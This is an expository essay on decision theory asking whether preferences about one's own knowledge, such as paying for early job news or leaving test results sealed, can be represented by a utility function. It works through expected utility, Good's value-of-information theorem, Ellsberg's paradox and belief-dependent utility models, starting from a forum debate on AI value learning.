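# Preferences over one's own knowledge and beliefs, and whether they fit a utility function

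## The dispute, and what it means to have a utility function

A preference over beliefs is a preference about what one knows or believes, held for its own sake rather than for its use in making decisions. Such preferences are common. People pay for news they can do nothing about, leave medical results unopened, and enjoy compliments they suspect are false. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, models a rational agent as having a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. In most applications the numbers depend on how the world turns out, and it isn't obvious where a preference for knowing or not knowing something would fit. Some writers take these preferences as evidence that people have no utility function, while others think a utility function can represent them without much trouble.

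Both views appear in an argument that began in March 2014 on the forum LessWrong. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how to give AI systems human values, had asked readers how they would ban pornography but not eroticism. He meant the question as practice for the harder job of making vague human concepts precise enough for a machine. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher who then posted as Squark, thought the only concept that needed to be precise was that of an agent with a given utility function. A machine with that concept could study a person, work out their utility function and maximise it.

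Armstrong replied that humans don't follow anything like a utility function, so the machine would be looking for something that doesn't exist. When pressed to explain, he said that people's preferences are circular, shift over time and depend on how someone frames the choice, and that people suffer over things they cannot affect. He also said, and repeated, that "humans have preference over their state of knowledge". He wrote that judgements of fact and values are "not disconnected" in humans. Supporters feel good when their team wins, though they contributed nothing. People accept false compliments. Someone on holiday will pay to find out early whether they got a job, even though they know they can't use the answer to make any relevant decision.

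Kosoy saw no difficulty in the holiday case. She argued that uncertainty makes people nervous, which is unpleasant, and that pleasure is one of the things people value for its own sake. The applicant who pays to end the suspense gets relief, which a utility function can include like anything else people value. Armstrong had called the behaviour incompatible with following a "standard" utility function. Kosoy answered that she didn't know what he meant by "standard", or even by "following". Much of the disagreement depends on what those two words mean, and making them precise requires some formal definitions.

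### Expected utility in one lottery

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers someone deciding whether to spend a year in the Caribbean living on a boat that may not be seaworthy. In the model, an outcome is a description of everything the agent cares about once the choice has played out. The three outcomes here are a year afloat without storm damage, a year afloat with storm damage, and life as usual at home. The agent prefers the undamaged boat to home and home to the damaged boat, and the utilities are numbers that represent this ranking.

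| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. The sailor's credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the outcome will happen. Living on the boat therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. This is more than 100, so the sailor should go.

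Suppose a surveyor who passes nine in ten seaworthy boats and three in ten unseaworthy ones passes this boat. Before the survey, the sailor's credence that the boat was seaworthy and would pass was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and that it was unseaworthy and would pass was 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Bayesian updating keeps only the possibilities that fit the evidence and rescales their credences to add up to 1. The sailor's prior of 0.5 that the boat is seaworthy therefore becomes a posterior of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and living on the boat now scores 155. If the boat had failed, the posterior would have been 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 and living on the boat would have scored 42.5, so the sailor would have stayed at home.

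The survey changed the sailor's credence but not the utilities of 200, 20 and 100. In the textbook picture, evidence affects only credences and desire determines only utilities. Armstrong says human beings lack this separation.

There is a harmless way in which utilities do depend on beliefs, and it is easy to confuse with the one he has in mind. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* give the example of wanting a hammer in order to hang a picture: the desire for the hammer rests on the belief that it will do the job. The general rule comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If A and B cannot both be true, then

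U(A or B) = U(A) × Cr(A given A or B) + U(B) × Cr(B given A or B),

where U stands for utility and Cr for credence. "A year on the boat" is an either-or of this kind, since it covers both the damaged and the undamaged year, and so its value rose from 110 to 155 when the surveyor passed the boat. The value of each fully described year stayed put. Armstrong's job applicant is different. Fix everything about the job, the salary and the date of the letter, and the applicant still cares about whether they spent the holiday knowing.

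### The axioms

The numbers in the table look arbitrary, and much of decision theory is about where they could come from. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer in 1944. They showed that an agent has a utility function if its preferences among lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) meet four conditions.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
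- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.

Continuity makes it possible to measure utilities. The sailor ranks home between the two boat outcomes, so there must be some credence in the boat's seaworthiness at which going and staying are equally attractive. With the utilities above, that credence is 4/9, because 4/9 × 200 + 5/9 × 20 = 100. If we don't know the utilities, we can find the credence at which the sailor is indifferent and use it to work out where home sits on the scale between the worst outcome and the best.

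An agent who satisfies all four conditions prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The utility function is not unique because, as Thoma explains, one can multiply every utility by a positive number and add a constant without changing any preference. The utilities 300, 120 and 200 would represent the sailor's preferences as well as 200, 20 and 100. Only the ratios between differences in utility stay fixed, so the theorem does not justify saying that an undamaged year is "twice as good" as staying at home.

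Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption. He divided a decision problem into acts, states of the world and outcomes. The agent chooses among acts but does not control the states (seaworthy or not), and an act together with a state determines an outcome. Savage derived both a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome from preferences among acts that satisfy his own axioms. His system assigns probabilities only to states and utilities only to outcomes, so its notation separates fact from value.

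None of these axioms restricts what outcomes can contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the result a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which values are appropriate. Wanting to count blades of grass is consistent with all four axioms, and so is wanting to know things for no reason. Whether such a preference fits a utility function then depends on what the modeller includes in the description of an outcome. Savage intended an outcome to cover "everything that might happen to the person". Thoma reports a more exact rule from the philosopher James Joyce. The description of an outcome is incomplete if the agent would prefer that outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. By this rule, "gets the job" is an incomplete description for an applicant who would rather get the job after knowing all week than after wondering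 all week.

So Kosoy's reply has good precedent, but it departs from much common practice, particularly in economics, where the outcomes are usually sums of money or bundles of goods. These are external outcomes, meaning descriptions that leave out the agent's own beliefs and feelings. If a utility function covers only external outcomes, an early answer that can't change any decision has no value. So if "standard" means a utility function of this kind, Armstrong is right about the holiday case.

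### Three things the phrase can mean

The phrase "following a utility function", or simply "having" one, is harder to pin down than "standard", because it has at least three meanings in the literature and both disputants switch among them.

Saying that an agent has a utility function can be a statement about choices alone: given a fixed list of outcomes, some utility function represents what the agent prefers. Thoma calls people who stop there constructivists, and Savage presented his own theory in this spirit. For a constructivist, a utility function is a convenient summary of preferences that satisfy the axioms. There is no hidden quantity behind the preferences, so someone whose preferences break the axioms is not failing to maximise one.

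In this sense, whether someone has a utility function can depend on how the outcomes are listed. Take Emily, from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, who can't decide between a red mug and a blue one and more or less arbitrarily buys the red. Someone then offers her £1 to swap, and she refuses. If the outcomes are just mugs and money, no utility function fits her choices, because she was indifferent between the mugs and so ought to take the blue one and the pound. A utility function fits if giving up a mug she already owned counts as a different outcome from never having had it. The same notes describe a man who takes the medium slice of cake when there are three sizes, but the small slice when there are only small and medium. His choices are inconsistent if the outcomes are just slices, but consistent if they also include whether he took the biggest slice on the plate, which he avoids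 out of politeness.

Saying that an agent has a utility function can also be a claim about the mind, that something in the agent corresponds to the numbers. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill thought of utility as pleasure and the absence of pain. Modern realists, as Thoma calls them, more often identify it with strength of desire. Realists, unlike constructivists, can say that a person has utilities but fails to maximise them through haste or confusion. Realism doesn't require the brain to store a value for each outcome and compute with it, though the most literal version of the view says that it does. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts bodily cravings, moral commitments and a person's self-image all as sources of utility, and allows that psychologists might find 23 separate factors inhibiting and reinforcing one another. It would still model this network with a single function,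 because a person facing a decision has to make one choice in the end.

In the remaining, explanatory sense, an agent has a utility function if ascribing one is the best compact account of what the agent does, mistakes included. Philosophers have long used decision theory this way. Donald Davidson argued that we can infer a person's beliefs and desires from their actions only by assuming that the person is roughly rational, and David Lewis showed that expected utility theory captures the assumptions Davidson needed. According to Thoma, the method assumes that choices mostly reflect preferences, that the agent mostly obeys the axioms, and that the resulting numbers match the agent's real beliefs and desires. The last assumption is the weakest, because a theorem that an agent *can* be represented as maximising expected utility does not rule out other representations of the same agent.

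Kosoy gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which often played less than ideal moves but, she thought, plainly had winning as its goal. She also sketched a definition of an agent's utility function. Let I(A, U) measure how intelligently agent A behaves, supposing that it is pursuing utility function U. Then A's utility function is the U for which A is most likely to outscore an agent picked at random. She conceded that the formula was unfinished and might have to favour simpler functions.

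Armstrong used the other two meanings, sometimes in the same comment. He denied that a utility function represents people's choices when he said that they violate transitivity and independence. He also denied that the mind contains a utility function, saying that nothing known about the brain points to a hidden box with a pure utility function that people implement poorly. Kosoy could grant both points, and more or less did. She accepted that humans are not ideal optimisers, and her definition doesn't require the brain to contain such a box.

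Her chess analogy has a weakness. Deep Blue's engineers built it to win, so there is independent evidence of its goal. There is no such evidence for a human being. Armstrong modeled a person as a set of modules, each pushing its own preferences, and a slower, more rational system that occasionally intervened to prevent losses. Kosoy answered that a chess program could combine quick rules of thumb with a slow search through future moves and still have one goal. That is true, but both parts of that program are methods of winning at chess, while the modules in a person may have different goals. If they do, several utility functions could explain the person about equally well. Her definition picks the one with the highest score, but she gave no argument that it would score clearly higher than the rest.

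Armstrong had proposed that when a person's choices conflict, an AI system should ask how they would like to resolve the conflict. Kosoy fairly asked in return what the person would be reporting if they had no consistent underlying preferences. Armstrong might have said that the person makes up their mind when asked, and that this is good enough. That would be a sensible position, but it means that asking partly creates the utility function.

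### Which complaint is about beliefs

Armstrong's list combined several complaints that are logically separate. For example, someone might prefer Rome to Paris, Paris to Lisbon and Lisbon to Rome. A travel agent could charge this person a small fee for each exchange and repeat the cycle until the money ran out, which the literature calls a money pump. This traveller has no utility function over destinations, but may not care at all about their own state of knowledge.

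For the reverse case, suppose a job applicant assigns a utility of 102 to getting the job and hearing early, 100 to getting it and hearing late, 2 to being turned down and hearing early, and 0 to being turned down and hearing late. The applicant will pay for early news whatever the chance of success. These preferences are complete and transitive, and the applicant can rank lotteries over the four outcomes by expected utility without breaking any axiom. The preferences might also stay the same for decades, however the question is worded.

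Framing effects and changes in taste over time are also separate from preferences about beliefs. A patient who accepts an operation described as having a 90 per cent survival rate, but refuses it when told it has a 10 per cent death rate, is responding to the description, and would do so even if they cared only about survival. Someone whose tastes drift has a different utility function each year, which is a problem for anyone who wants to program a machine with it. Kosoy thought that the drift must be slow, since people would otherwise not behave coherently, and that a programmer should use the function the person has at the time.

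Philosophers who look for preferences that expected utility theory cannot handle have mostly not considered preferences about one's own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

Armstrong did connect the holiday case with one of the four by calling it an example of ambiguity aversion, but this was a mistake. Thoma defines ambiguity aversion as a bias in favour of bets with known probabilities over bets whose probabilities the agent has no basis for assigning. The classic demonstration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or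 yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies a credence in black below one third, while the second implies a credence in yellow below one third and therefore a credence in black above one third. No single set of credences produces both choices, so anyone who makes them violates Savage's axioms, at least if the outcomes are just winning and not winning the money.

The applicant on holiday may face no ambiguity about the odds. They may know that the firm will toss a fair coin to choose between two finalists, and still pay to hear the result on Tuesday instead of Friday. Their credences are coherent, and whether the applicant has a utility function depends on whether the description of an outcome may include "knew on Tuesday".

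## Why a utility function over external outcomes gives knowledge no value of its own

If the modeller leaves "knew on Tuesday" out of the outcomes, the utility function covers only external outcomes such as the job, the salary and the weather. Information can still have instrumental value, which is the gain in expected utility when knowing more helps a person choose better. By a theorem usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, this value is never negative when the information is free, and it is zero when the information would not change what the person does.

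### A forecast worth 1.8

Someone about to leave the house thinks the chance of rain is 0.3. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance but keeps off the rain, so it has a utility of 6 whether or not it rains. Going without is better on a dry day and much worse on a wet one.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Without further information, the walker leaves the umbrella at home and has an expected utility of 7. With a perfect forecast, the walker would take the umbrella only if the forecast is rain. Before the walker hears the forecast, the expected utility is then 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8, so the forecast is worth 1.8. All of the gain comes from wet days, since on dry days the walker leaves the umbrella at home with or without the forecast.

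Real forecasts make mistakes. One might predict rain on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. The probability that it predicts rain is 0.38. If it does, the walker's credence in rain rises to about 0.63; otherwise it falls to about 0.10. The walker takes the umbrella only if the forecast predicts rain. The expected utility is then 7.88, so this forecast is worth 0.88.

A poorer forecast might predict rain on half of wet days and 40 per cent of dry ones. The walker's credence in rain would then be about 0.35 after a prediction of rain and 0.26 after a prediction of dry weather. This forecast carries some information about the weather, but it is worth nothing to the walker because the best choice at either credence is still to leave the umbrella at home.

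### Why free information can't hurt

Let q be the walker's credence in rain, and let V(q) be the expected utility of the best act at that credence. Here

V(q) = the larger of 6 and 10 × (1 − q).

Each act is a straight line on a graph with q along the bottom, and V follows whichever line is higher. V falls from 10 at q = 0 to 6 at q = 0.4, where the two acts tie, and is flat after that. A curve made from the highest of several straight lines is always convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two points on the curve never passes below it.

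The proof also needs the fact that, in Bayesian updating, the possible posteriors average out to the prior. The 80 per cent forecast moves the walker's credence to 0.63 with probability 0.38 and to 0.10 with probability 0.62, and the weighted average is 0.3, the walker's prior. If the walker expected the forecast to raise their credence on average, they should have raised it already.

Now draw a line between the points on the curve at 0.10 and 0.63. Its height at 0.3 is 7.88, the expected utility of deciding after the forecast. The curve itself is at 7 there, the expected utility of deciding now. The gap between them is the value of the forecast, and because V is convex the gap can't be negative. In general,

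expected value of V(posterior) ≥ V(prior).

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a version of the proof that needs no graph. It multiplies the probability of each forecast by the expected utility of each act given that forecast. For the perfect forecast, taking the umbrella gets 1.8 under "rain" and 4.2 under "dry", and going without gets 0 and 7. An uninformed walker has to add the two values for each act and then pick the better total, which is 7. An informed walker can pick the better act for each forecast and then add, which gives 1.8 + 7 = 8.8. Picking before adding never gives a smaller result, because the informed walker can ignore the forecast and choose the same act both times.

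Good published his proof in 1967, in a three-page note called "On the Principle of Total Evidence". The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, and Good answered that the extra evidence leads to better decisions. Savage had already proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched another in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. The statistician David Blackwell had also worked on comparing sources of information. He counted one source as more informative than another if everybody would at least weakly prefer it, whatever their aims and options.

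De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that information is worthless exactly when some act that is best at the prior is still best at every posterior the information could produce. For the walker, that means every possible posterior stays at or below 0.4. They also show that information matters most to people who are undecided between acts. A perfect forecast is worth 2.4 to a walker whose credence in rain is 0.4, and who is therefore indifferent between the acts, but only 2 to one whose credence is 0.5. Someone who disliked uncertainty itself would presumably value the forecast most at 0.5. In this model, uncertainty lowers the walker's expected utility only if it might lead to the wrong choice.

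A longer menu of acts makes the walker more sensitive to evidence. Ramsey assumed that the agent could adjust an act continuously, as an investor can put any sum into a risky asset. V then curves everywhere, so any relevant evidence is worth something, however faint. But faint evidence may not be worth much. De Lara and Gossner find that when the best act changes smoothly with the credence, the value of information is roughly proportional to the average squared distance between posterior and prior.

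### The applicant's news

The applicant on holiday has a credence of 0.5 in getting the job. Suppose getting it is worth 100 and being turned down is worth 0. The only decision left this week is whether to spend the day at the beach or in a museum, and the applicant likes the museum 5 points less whatever the firm has decided. If q is now the credence in getting the job, the beach has an expected utility of 100q and the museum 100q − 5. These lines are parallel, so the beach is best at every credence and V is the straight line 100q.

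Early news will move V to 100 or to 0, with equal probability. The average is 50, which is what V was before, so the news is worth 0. If the applicant pays £10 for it, they end up £10 poorer whether or not they get the job, and gain nothing in return. Under the model, paying for the news is therefore a mistake, even if the price is one penny.

The applicant pays anyway, so the model is wrong somewhere, probably in its list of outcomes. The applicant described earlier, who assigned 2 extra points to hearing early, satisfies every axiom and will give up as many as 2 points for the news. The payment is therefore inconsistent with utility functions whose outcomes omit beliefs, but not with the rest of expected utility theory. A modeller who follows Kosoy and counts the applicant's nervousness as part of the outcome is changing the assumption that failed. The theorem also doesn't imply that knowledge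 has no value of its own, because it covers only the use of knowledge in decisions. Skyrms allows that knowledge may be an end in itself before turning to that use.

Another possible explanation is that the applicant has to sign a lease on Wednesday and the modeller doesn't know about it. This is hard to rule out. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that one decision problem gives every possible piece of information at least as much value as another does if, and only if, it amounts to the other problem plus a separate, parallel decision, with the utilities of the two added together. A general desire for news can therefore look just like a decision that the observer has missed. Seeing someone pay for news shows that they value it for its own sake only if one also knows that they have no decision in which to use it.

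Avoiding news is harder to explain away in this way. If the theorem's conditions hold, no extra decision, hidden or not, can give free information a negative value. Under those conditions, a patient who pays to keep a test result sealed is stronger evidence against the model than an applicant who pays to open a letter.

### Where the theorem fails

The conditions are easy to overlook because the umbrella example satisfies them all. The person must update by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act, and must be sure in advance of doing both. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason to refuse the experiment, as does a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act.

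Finding out must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. Costello lights the match to make sure it is dry, which uses it up before it is needed.

The theorem also fails when other people react to what someone has learned. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit this point to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that such reactions can leave people worse off. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy one of their harvests, with equal chances for each. For either of them, a whole harvest has a utility of 10, half a harvest 7 and no harvest 0. If they agree to share whatever survives, each can count on 7. But if a free and accurate forecast reveals whose field will flood before they agree, the farmer whose field is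 safe has no reason to share. Each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Both are 2 points worse off because they could have agreed to share only while neither knew whose field would flood.

The remaining condition is that the person's choice must not bear on which state of the world is actual. Some decision theorists deliberately consider cases that violate it, such as Newcomb's problem. A psychologist has put $1,000 in a transparent box. She has also put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the subject would take only that box, and nothing in it if she predicted that the subject would take both. Suppose her predictions are right 70 per cent of the time. On Jeffrey's theory, which treats an act as evidence about the state of the world, taking only the opaque box is worth $700,000 and taking both is worth $301,000. Now suppose she offers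 the subject a free look inside the opaque box before choosing. A follower of Jeffrey's theory can foresee that after looking they would take both boxes, whatever they saw. Taking both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so, as Skyrms points out, they would presumably refuse to look.

None of these explanations applies to the job applicant. The firm has already decided, no rival is waiting to exploit the applicant's knowledge, and opening the letter doesn't change what is in it. But similar explanations do account for some refusals of information. A person may turn down a genetic test because an insurer would see the result. As with the farmers, explaining this choice doesn't require a preference over beliefs.

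The theorem also holds more widely than these cases may suggest. Skyrms shows that the person doesn't have to learn any definite proposition. They may receive a vague impression, or just think the matter over, as long as they regard the coming change in their credences as genuine learning. By this he means that, supposing their future credence will be some number, they would adopt that number now. Their expected posterior then equals their prior, and the rest of the proof still works. So on the standard model, the applicant's news is worth 0 whether it comes as a signed contract or as a hint from a friend in the personnel office.

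### Ambiguity and the wish to know the odds

In the holiday case, the applicant wants to hear sooner, whatever the odds. This is a preference for early resolution of uncertainty, though Armstrong called it ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's experiment, the timing is the same for every bet, but the bettor knows more about the odds of some bets than others.

On the usual description of the outcomes, Ellsberg's bettors violate Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that if two acts lead to the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. The prizes for the four bets on Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones are as follows.

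| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing, and the two lower bets both pay $100. The principle requires ignoring the yellow column, and without it the lower pair is identical to the upper pair. Anyone who prefers red to black should therefore prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but most people prefer the reverse.

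Many theorists have responded by changing the rule for choosing. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a post on LessWrong, lists several such rules, including maxmin expected utility. Under this rule, the bettor considers every probability of black from 0 to 2/3, rather than settling on one, and judges each bet by its worst case. If $100 is worth 100 points, the bet on red scores 33 and the bet on black 0, while "black or yellow" scores 67 and "red or yellow" 33. The bettor therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most people do.

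A drawback of the new rule is that someone who follows it may reject free information. Suppose the bettor has chosen "black or yellow", and a bystander offers to say whether the ball is yellow before the bet becomes final. If it is yellow, both "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" win. If it isn't, the bettor has to compare red with black. After they update each of the possible credences separately, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, while the chance of red is at least 1/3. Red has the better worst case, so they would switch to "red or yellow". But before hearing anything they rated that bet at 33 and their own at 67, so they would rather not be told, and might even pay the bystander not to tell them.

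Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in 2009 that such consequences are unreasonable enough to cast doubt on the theories. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the consequences reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when people don't know the odds. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* goes further and claims that nobody can turn ambiguity aversion into a money pump. The news does the bettor at the urn no harm if they can stick to a plan and keep "black or yellow" after hearing it. If they can't, the bystander can charge them a fee and leave them with the bet they already had. The bettor's reason for not wanting to know is strategic, since they are guarding against their own later choice and need not find the knowledge unpleasant.

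One can also keep Savage's rule and redefine the outcomes. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and the other holds an unknown mixture. Many people avoid the unknown urn whether they are betting on red or on black, though red and black can't both make up less than half of its balls. The blog essay *Ambiguity by Design* concludes that these people were "fleeing the feeling of not knowing the probability". The choices alone don't establish that, since a maxmin bettor would make them even without that feeling. But if the essay is right, "lost, on a bet whose odds I knew" and "lost, on a bet whose odds I didn't know" are different outcomes.

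Suppose the person betting on the three-colour urn has a credence of 1/3 in each colour and loses 5 points for taking any bet with unknown odds. A bet on red then scores 33 and a bet on black 28, while "black or yellow" scores 67 and "red or yellow" 62. Ordinary expected utility now yields the usual preferences. The sure-thing principle no longer applies, because the bets on red and on black lead to different outcomes even when the ball is yellow. On this account, ambiguity aversion is a preference about one's own state of knowledge. It differs from the applicant's preference, but a utility function can likewise represent it only if the description of the outcome includes what the person knew.

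## Counting the state of belief as part of the outcome

The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy worked out a general form for a utility function whose outcomes include what the person believed. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to people who have anticipatory feelings, such as hope, dread or anxiety about something they don't yet know. Their agent maximises the expected value of

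u(external outcome, credence),

where the credence is the one the agent has while waiting. This is a belief-dependent utility, meaning a utility function in which the agent's own credences are part of the outcome. The rule for choosing is the same as the sailor's, and only the list of outcomes is longer. "Gets the job" is now several outcomes, such as getting it after a week of being sure and getting it after a week at even odds.

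### Nervousness, hope and the shape of a curve

Suppose the job is worth 100 points to the applicant on holiday, whose credence in getting it is q. Waiting makes the applicant nervous, which subtracts 4q(1 − q) points. This loss is 0 when they are sure either way and largest, at 1 point, when q is 0.5.

| | Gets the job | Turned down | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears at once | 100 | 0 | 50 |
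| Waits at a credence of 0.5 | 99 | −1 | 49 |

Early news is worth 1 point to the applicant, even though they can't use it for anything. This example puts numbers on Kosoy's explanation of the holiday case. Under a simpler function, in which hearing early always adds 2 points, the applicant would give up the same number of points for early news whatever the odds. The nervous applicant would give up 1 point at a credence of 0.5, 0.36 at 0.9 and only 0.04 at 0.99, so an observer could tell the two functions apart by varying the odds.

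Another applicant isn't nervous but enjoys hoping, and their hope is worth √q points. At a credence of 0.5, the hope is worth 0.71. If they open the letter, it is worth 1 when the news is good and 0 when the news is bad, which averages 0.5. The applicant would therefore give up as much as 0.21 points to keep the letter sealed. The most they would ever give up is 0.25, when their chance of getting the job is one in four.

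A third applicant enjoys the prospect of the job in proportion to its probability, q, so the feeling is worth q points. It is worth 0.5 points before the news and 0.5 on average afterwards, so the news itself is worth nothing. This applicant's utility also depends on beliefs, but they don't care when they find out.

Whether the person is better off knowing depends on how the value of the feeling curves when plotted against the credence q. On a straight line from its value at q = 0 to its value at q = 1, the height at the present credence is the average value of the feeling once the person knows. A concave curve, like the square root, lies above the line, so the person is better off not knowing. A convex curve, like minus 4q(1 − q), lies below the line, so the person wants to know. The curve V in the proof of Good's theorem had to be convex because the walker could pick the best act at every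 credence, but the applicant can't pick the best feeling at every credence, so the curve for feelings need not be convex.

Partial news works the same way. Suppose a hint will move the credence from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. The nervous applicant's disutility falls from 1 to 0.75 in both cases, so the hint is worth 0.25. The hopeful applicant loses about 0.02 by hearing it.

When there is also a decision to make, the instrumental value of the news and its effect on feelings add together. If the hopeful applicant has to sign a lease on Wednesday, they will open the letter if knowing the result would improve that choice by 0.5 points, but leave it sealed if the improvement would be only 0.1. Good's theorem still holds for the part of the value that comes from the lease, but the total value of the news can be negative.

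A person with one fixed utility function can also want some news and avoid other news. Suppose a job applicant is both hopeful and nervous, and that having a chance q of getting the job feels worth √q − 4q(1 − q) to them. At even odds, waiting is worth −0.29 and knowing is worth 0.5 on average, so they would give up as much as 0.79 in utility to hear. At a chance of one in a hundred, waiting is worth 0.06 and knowing 0.01, so they would give up as much as 0.05 to avoid hearing. They would open a letter from a firm with two finalists but leave one from a firm with a hundred finalists sealed.

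Caplin and Leahy also showed that anticipatory feelings may lead to time inconsistency, in which a person makes a plan and later wants to abandon it. Suppose an investor with the same nervousness function has until Friday to choose between a sure 49.5 points and a fair coin toss for 100 points or nothing. On Monday the coin toss is worth 49, which is 50 minus 1 for a week of nervousness, so the investor plans to take the sure thing and has a calm week. By Friday the week is over, so the coin toss is worth 50 and the investor wants to switch. An investor who foresees this will expect to gamble and will therefore worry all week, which reduces the value to 49.

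The investor's tastes haven't changed. On both Monday and Friday, the best possible history is a calm week followed by the gamble, which is worth 50. But the week is calm only if the investor expects to play safe, so the utility function assigns a number to an outcome that nobody who correctly predicts their own choices can choose. This doesn't happen when outcomes are external, since the sailor's predictions about their own behaviour don't affect the value of a year on a boat.

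### Why good news can't be the plan

The hopeful applicant would enjoy the week more at a credence of 0.9 than at 0.5, so they might consider looking for encouraging news. If they are Bayesian, looking can't raise their credence on average, because their possible posteriors must average to their prior, as the walker's did.

The applicant can still choose how their beliefs spread around that average. A source might raise their credence from 0.5 to 0.55 nine times in ten. It must then lower their credence to 0.05 the other one time in ten, since 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Someone who consults this source will usually come away a little happier, but will occasionally get a shock.

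Such choices can matter a lot. Suppose an applicant has a good week if their credence that they got the job is at least 0.6, and a miserable one otherwise. Their credence is now 0.5, so they are heading for a miserable week. A friend in the personnel office knows the result and agrees to follow a rule that the applicant also knows. If the applicant has the job, the friend will say that things look promising. If not, the friend will say the same thing two times in three, and otherwise admit that the firm chose someone else. The applicant will hear "promising" with probability 5/6, and Bayesian updating will then raise their credence to 0.5 / (5/6) = 0.6. The applicant now has a good week five times in six, although their average credence is still 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0 = 0.5. The friend can't do better by always saying "promising", because the word would then carry no information and the credence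 would stay at 0.5.

The averaging rule is the only limit on what information can do to a Bayesian's beliefs. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) cites an earlier result by Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow that for any spread of posteriors whose average is the prior, some source of information produces it. *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences* (Dillenberger and Raymond, 2020) builds the same limit into its account of belief-dependent utility. Its agents gain utility from their beliefs but can affect them only by choosing what to learn. Other economists have modelled people who raise their credences without evidence. The averaging rule doesn't apply to those people, because they don't update as Bayesians.

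### A taste for timing, without beliefs

David Kreps and Evan Porteus modelled a preference for early or late news in 1978 without mentioning beliefs or feelings. Lazrak explains in *Generalized Stochastic Differential Utility and Preference for Information* (2004) that, in the ordinary model, a person whose consumption plan is fixed does not care how early they learn what they will consume. Kreps and Porteus relaxed this by changing how the person evaluates a lottery that resolves in stages.

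In the applicant's case, the calculation starts from Friday and works backwards. For each thing the applicant might know on Tuesday, v is the expected utility of what is still to come, which is 100q when the job is worth 100. The calculation then applies a function W to v and averages W(v) over everything the applicant might learn on Tuesday. If W is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility and the timing makes no difference. If W(v) is v²/100, an applicant who will hear nothing until Friday has v = 50 on Tuesday, which gives W = 25. One who hears on Tuesday has v = 100 or v = 0, and the average W is 50, so the applicant prefers early news. If W(v) is 10√v, the average W is about 71 for waiting and 50 for hearing early, so the applicant prefers late news. As with the applicant's feelings, a convex function produces a preference for early news and a concave one produces a preference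 for late news.

This happens because v depends on the applicant's credence, so any function of v is also a function of the credence. Dillenberger and Raymond prove that Caplin and Leahy's model overlaps with the family of models that began with Kreps and Porteus. For any agent of the Kreps–Porteus type, an agent with suitable anticipatory feelings would make the same choices among two-stage lotteries. So nobody can tell from these choices alone whether the applicant dreads waiting or simply likes things settled early.

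The models differ when there are more than two possible results. Suppose the applicant might get a dream job worth 100, a decent job worth 50 or nothing. On Tuesday, one piece of news would make the decent job certain, and another would leave an even chance of the dream job or nothing. In both cases v is 50, so a Kreps–Porteus applicant values the two situations equally. Caplin and Leahy's applicant may be calm in the first and anxious in the second, because their utility can depend on the whole set of credences, not just the expected utility they produce.

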